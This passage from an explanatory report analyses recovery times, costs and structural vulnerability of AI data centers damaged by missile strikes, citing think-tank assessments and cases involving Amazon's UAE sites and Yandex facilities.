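| New sheets and purlins over a few bays | 1–3 months |
| New frame, roof and services for one compartment | 6–12 months |
| Complete new shell | 9–18 months |
| Replacement AI racks | 3–12 months, longer in a shortage |
| Large chillers | 6–12 months |
| Large power transformer | 2–4 years |

Owners can order equipment while builders work on the shell, so delivery and construction times overlap. If the damage is local and the outdoor plant survives, the affected part of the hall could be back in service within a year. If the explosion also destroys the main transformer, even undamaged racks may be without power for much longer, unless the grid company has a spare or can provide another connection.

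The delay is expensive because chips lose value while idle. In the contained fire, 300 racks worth $900 million survive. If their useful life is five years, the owner loses about $15 million of that value each month they are off. Even the disputed $10 million shelter would pay for itself if it saved a transformer and prevented one month of delay. The same reasoning supports keeping a spare transformer some distance away.

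Paying more does not always shorten the wait for replacement equipment. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that civilian and military data centers depend on the same supplies of copper, transformer steel and optical components. A war that damages several sites may therefore increase demand for them just when owners need replacements. Export controls can make the wait indefinite. If the strikes damaged the American-designed chips in Yandex's supercomputers, the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have difficulty replacing them.

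Factory-made power and cooling units could shorten repair work on site. *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) describes new designs that move complexity from the construction site to the factory. A contractor could replace a damaged unit with a tested one, but the manufacturer would still need the same transformers, pumps and electronics to build it.

Amazon had not fully restored its UAE sites after 198 days, so a schedule that assumes a quick recovery may be too optimistic. Amazon was working in a region where fighting could resume, and the owner of a similar hall might finish sooner in peacetime.

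### How vulnerable are these sites?

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in October 2026 that data centers are especially vulnerable because they are large, they can't be moved and their systems are integrated. It added that they are hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. *Data Center Warfare* makes a similar case about the largest AI campuses, which concentrate great economic and military value in a few places.

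A large campus is hard to hide and defend, but one warhead damages a smaller share of it. The local damage in the worked example covers 5 per cent of one hall, or 0.5 per cent of a campus of ten such halls. A small data center in one building could lose everything to the same explosion. The large campus loses this advantage if all of it depends on one substation and that substation is damaged.

A data hall can't be moved, so an attacker can find it years in advance, but the owner also has time to build walls, bury cables and rehearse a shutdown. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that technology companies have no armies or air defences of their own, so they depend on governments to stop missiles.

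Which side is right depends mostly on how integrated the site is. The Council's argument fits the hall with one cooling loop much better than the hall with four compartments and four loops, because damage to 5 per cent of the single-loop hall can stop everything. Yandex reported losing only some modules at its Kaluga site, which suggests that partial losses are possible in practice, but Sasovo's complete shutdown shows that an owner cannot count on them.

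For ordinary websites and databases, the loss of a building can be a short interruption because the work can move elsewhere. The Council notes that most of Amazon's affected customers resumed operations in other regions. Yandex said in 2019 that it kept copies of stored files in four zones, though customers had to back up their own virtual machines, according to Meduza. AI computing is harder to move. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends spare capacity but finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

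The Council's argument is therefore strongest for large training runs in halls with shared services, and weakest for divided sites whose customers keep copies and spare capacity elsewhere. Repeated attacks strengthen it in both cases. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that new strikes damage grid equipment before crews have finished repairing it. Even if a fire wall saves three quarters of a hall in the first attack, the explosion may destroy its door or seals, and the owner may not be able to replace them before the next attack.
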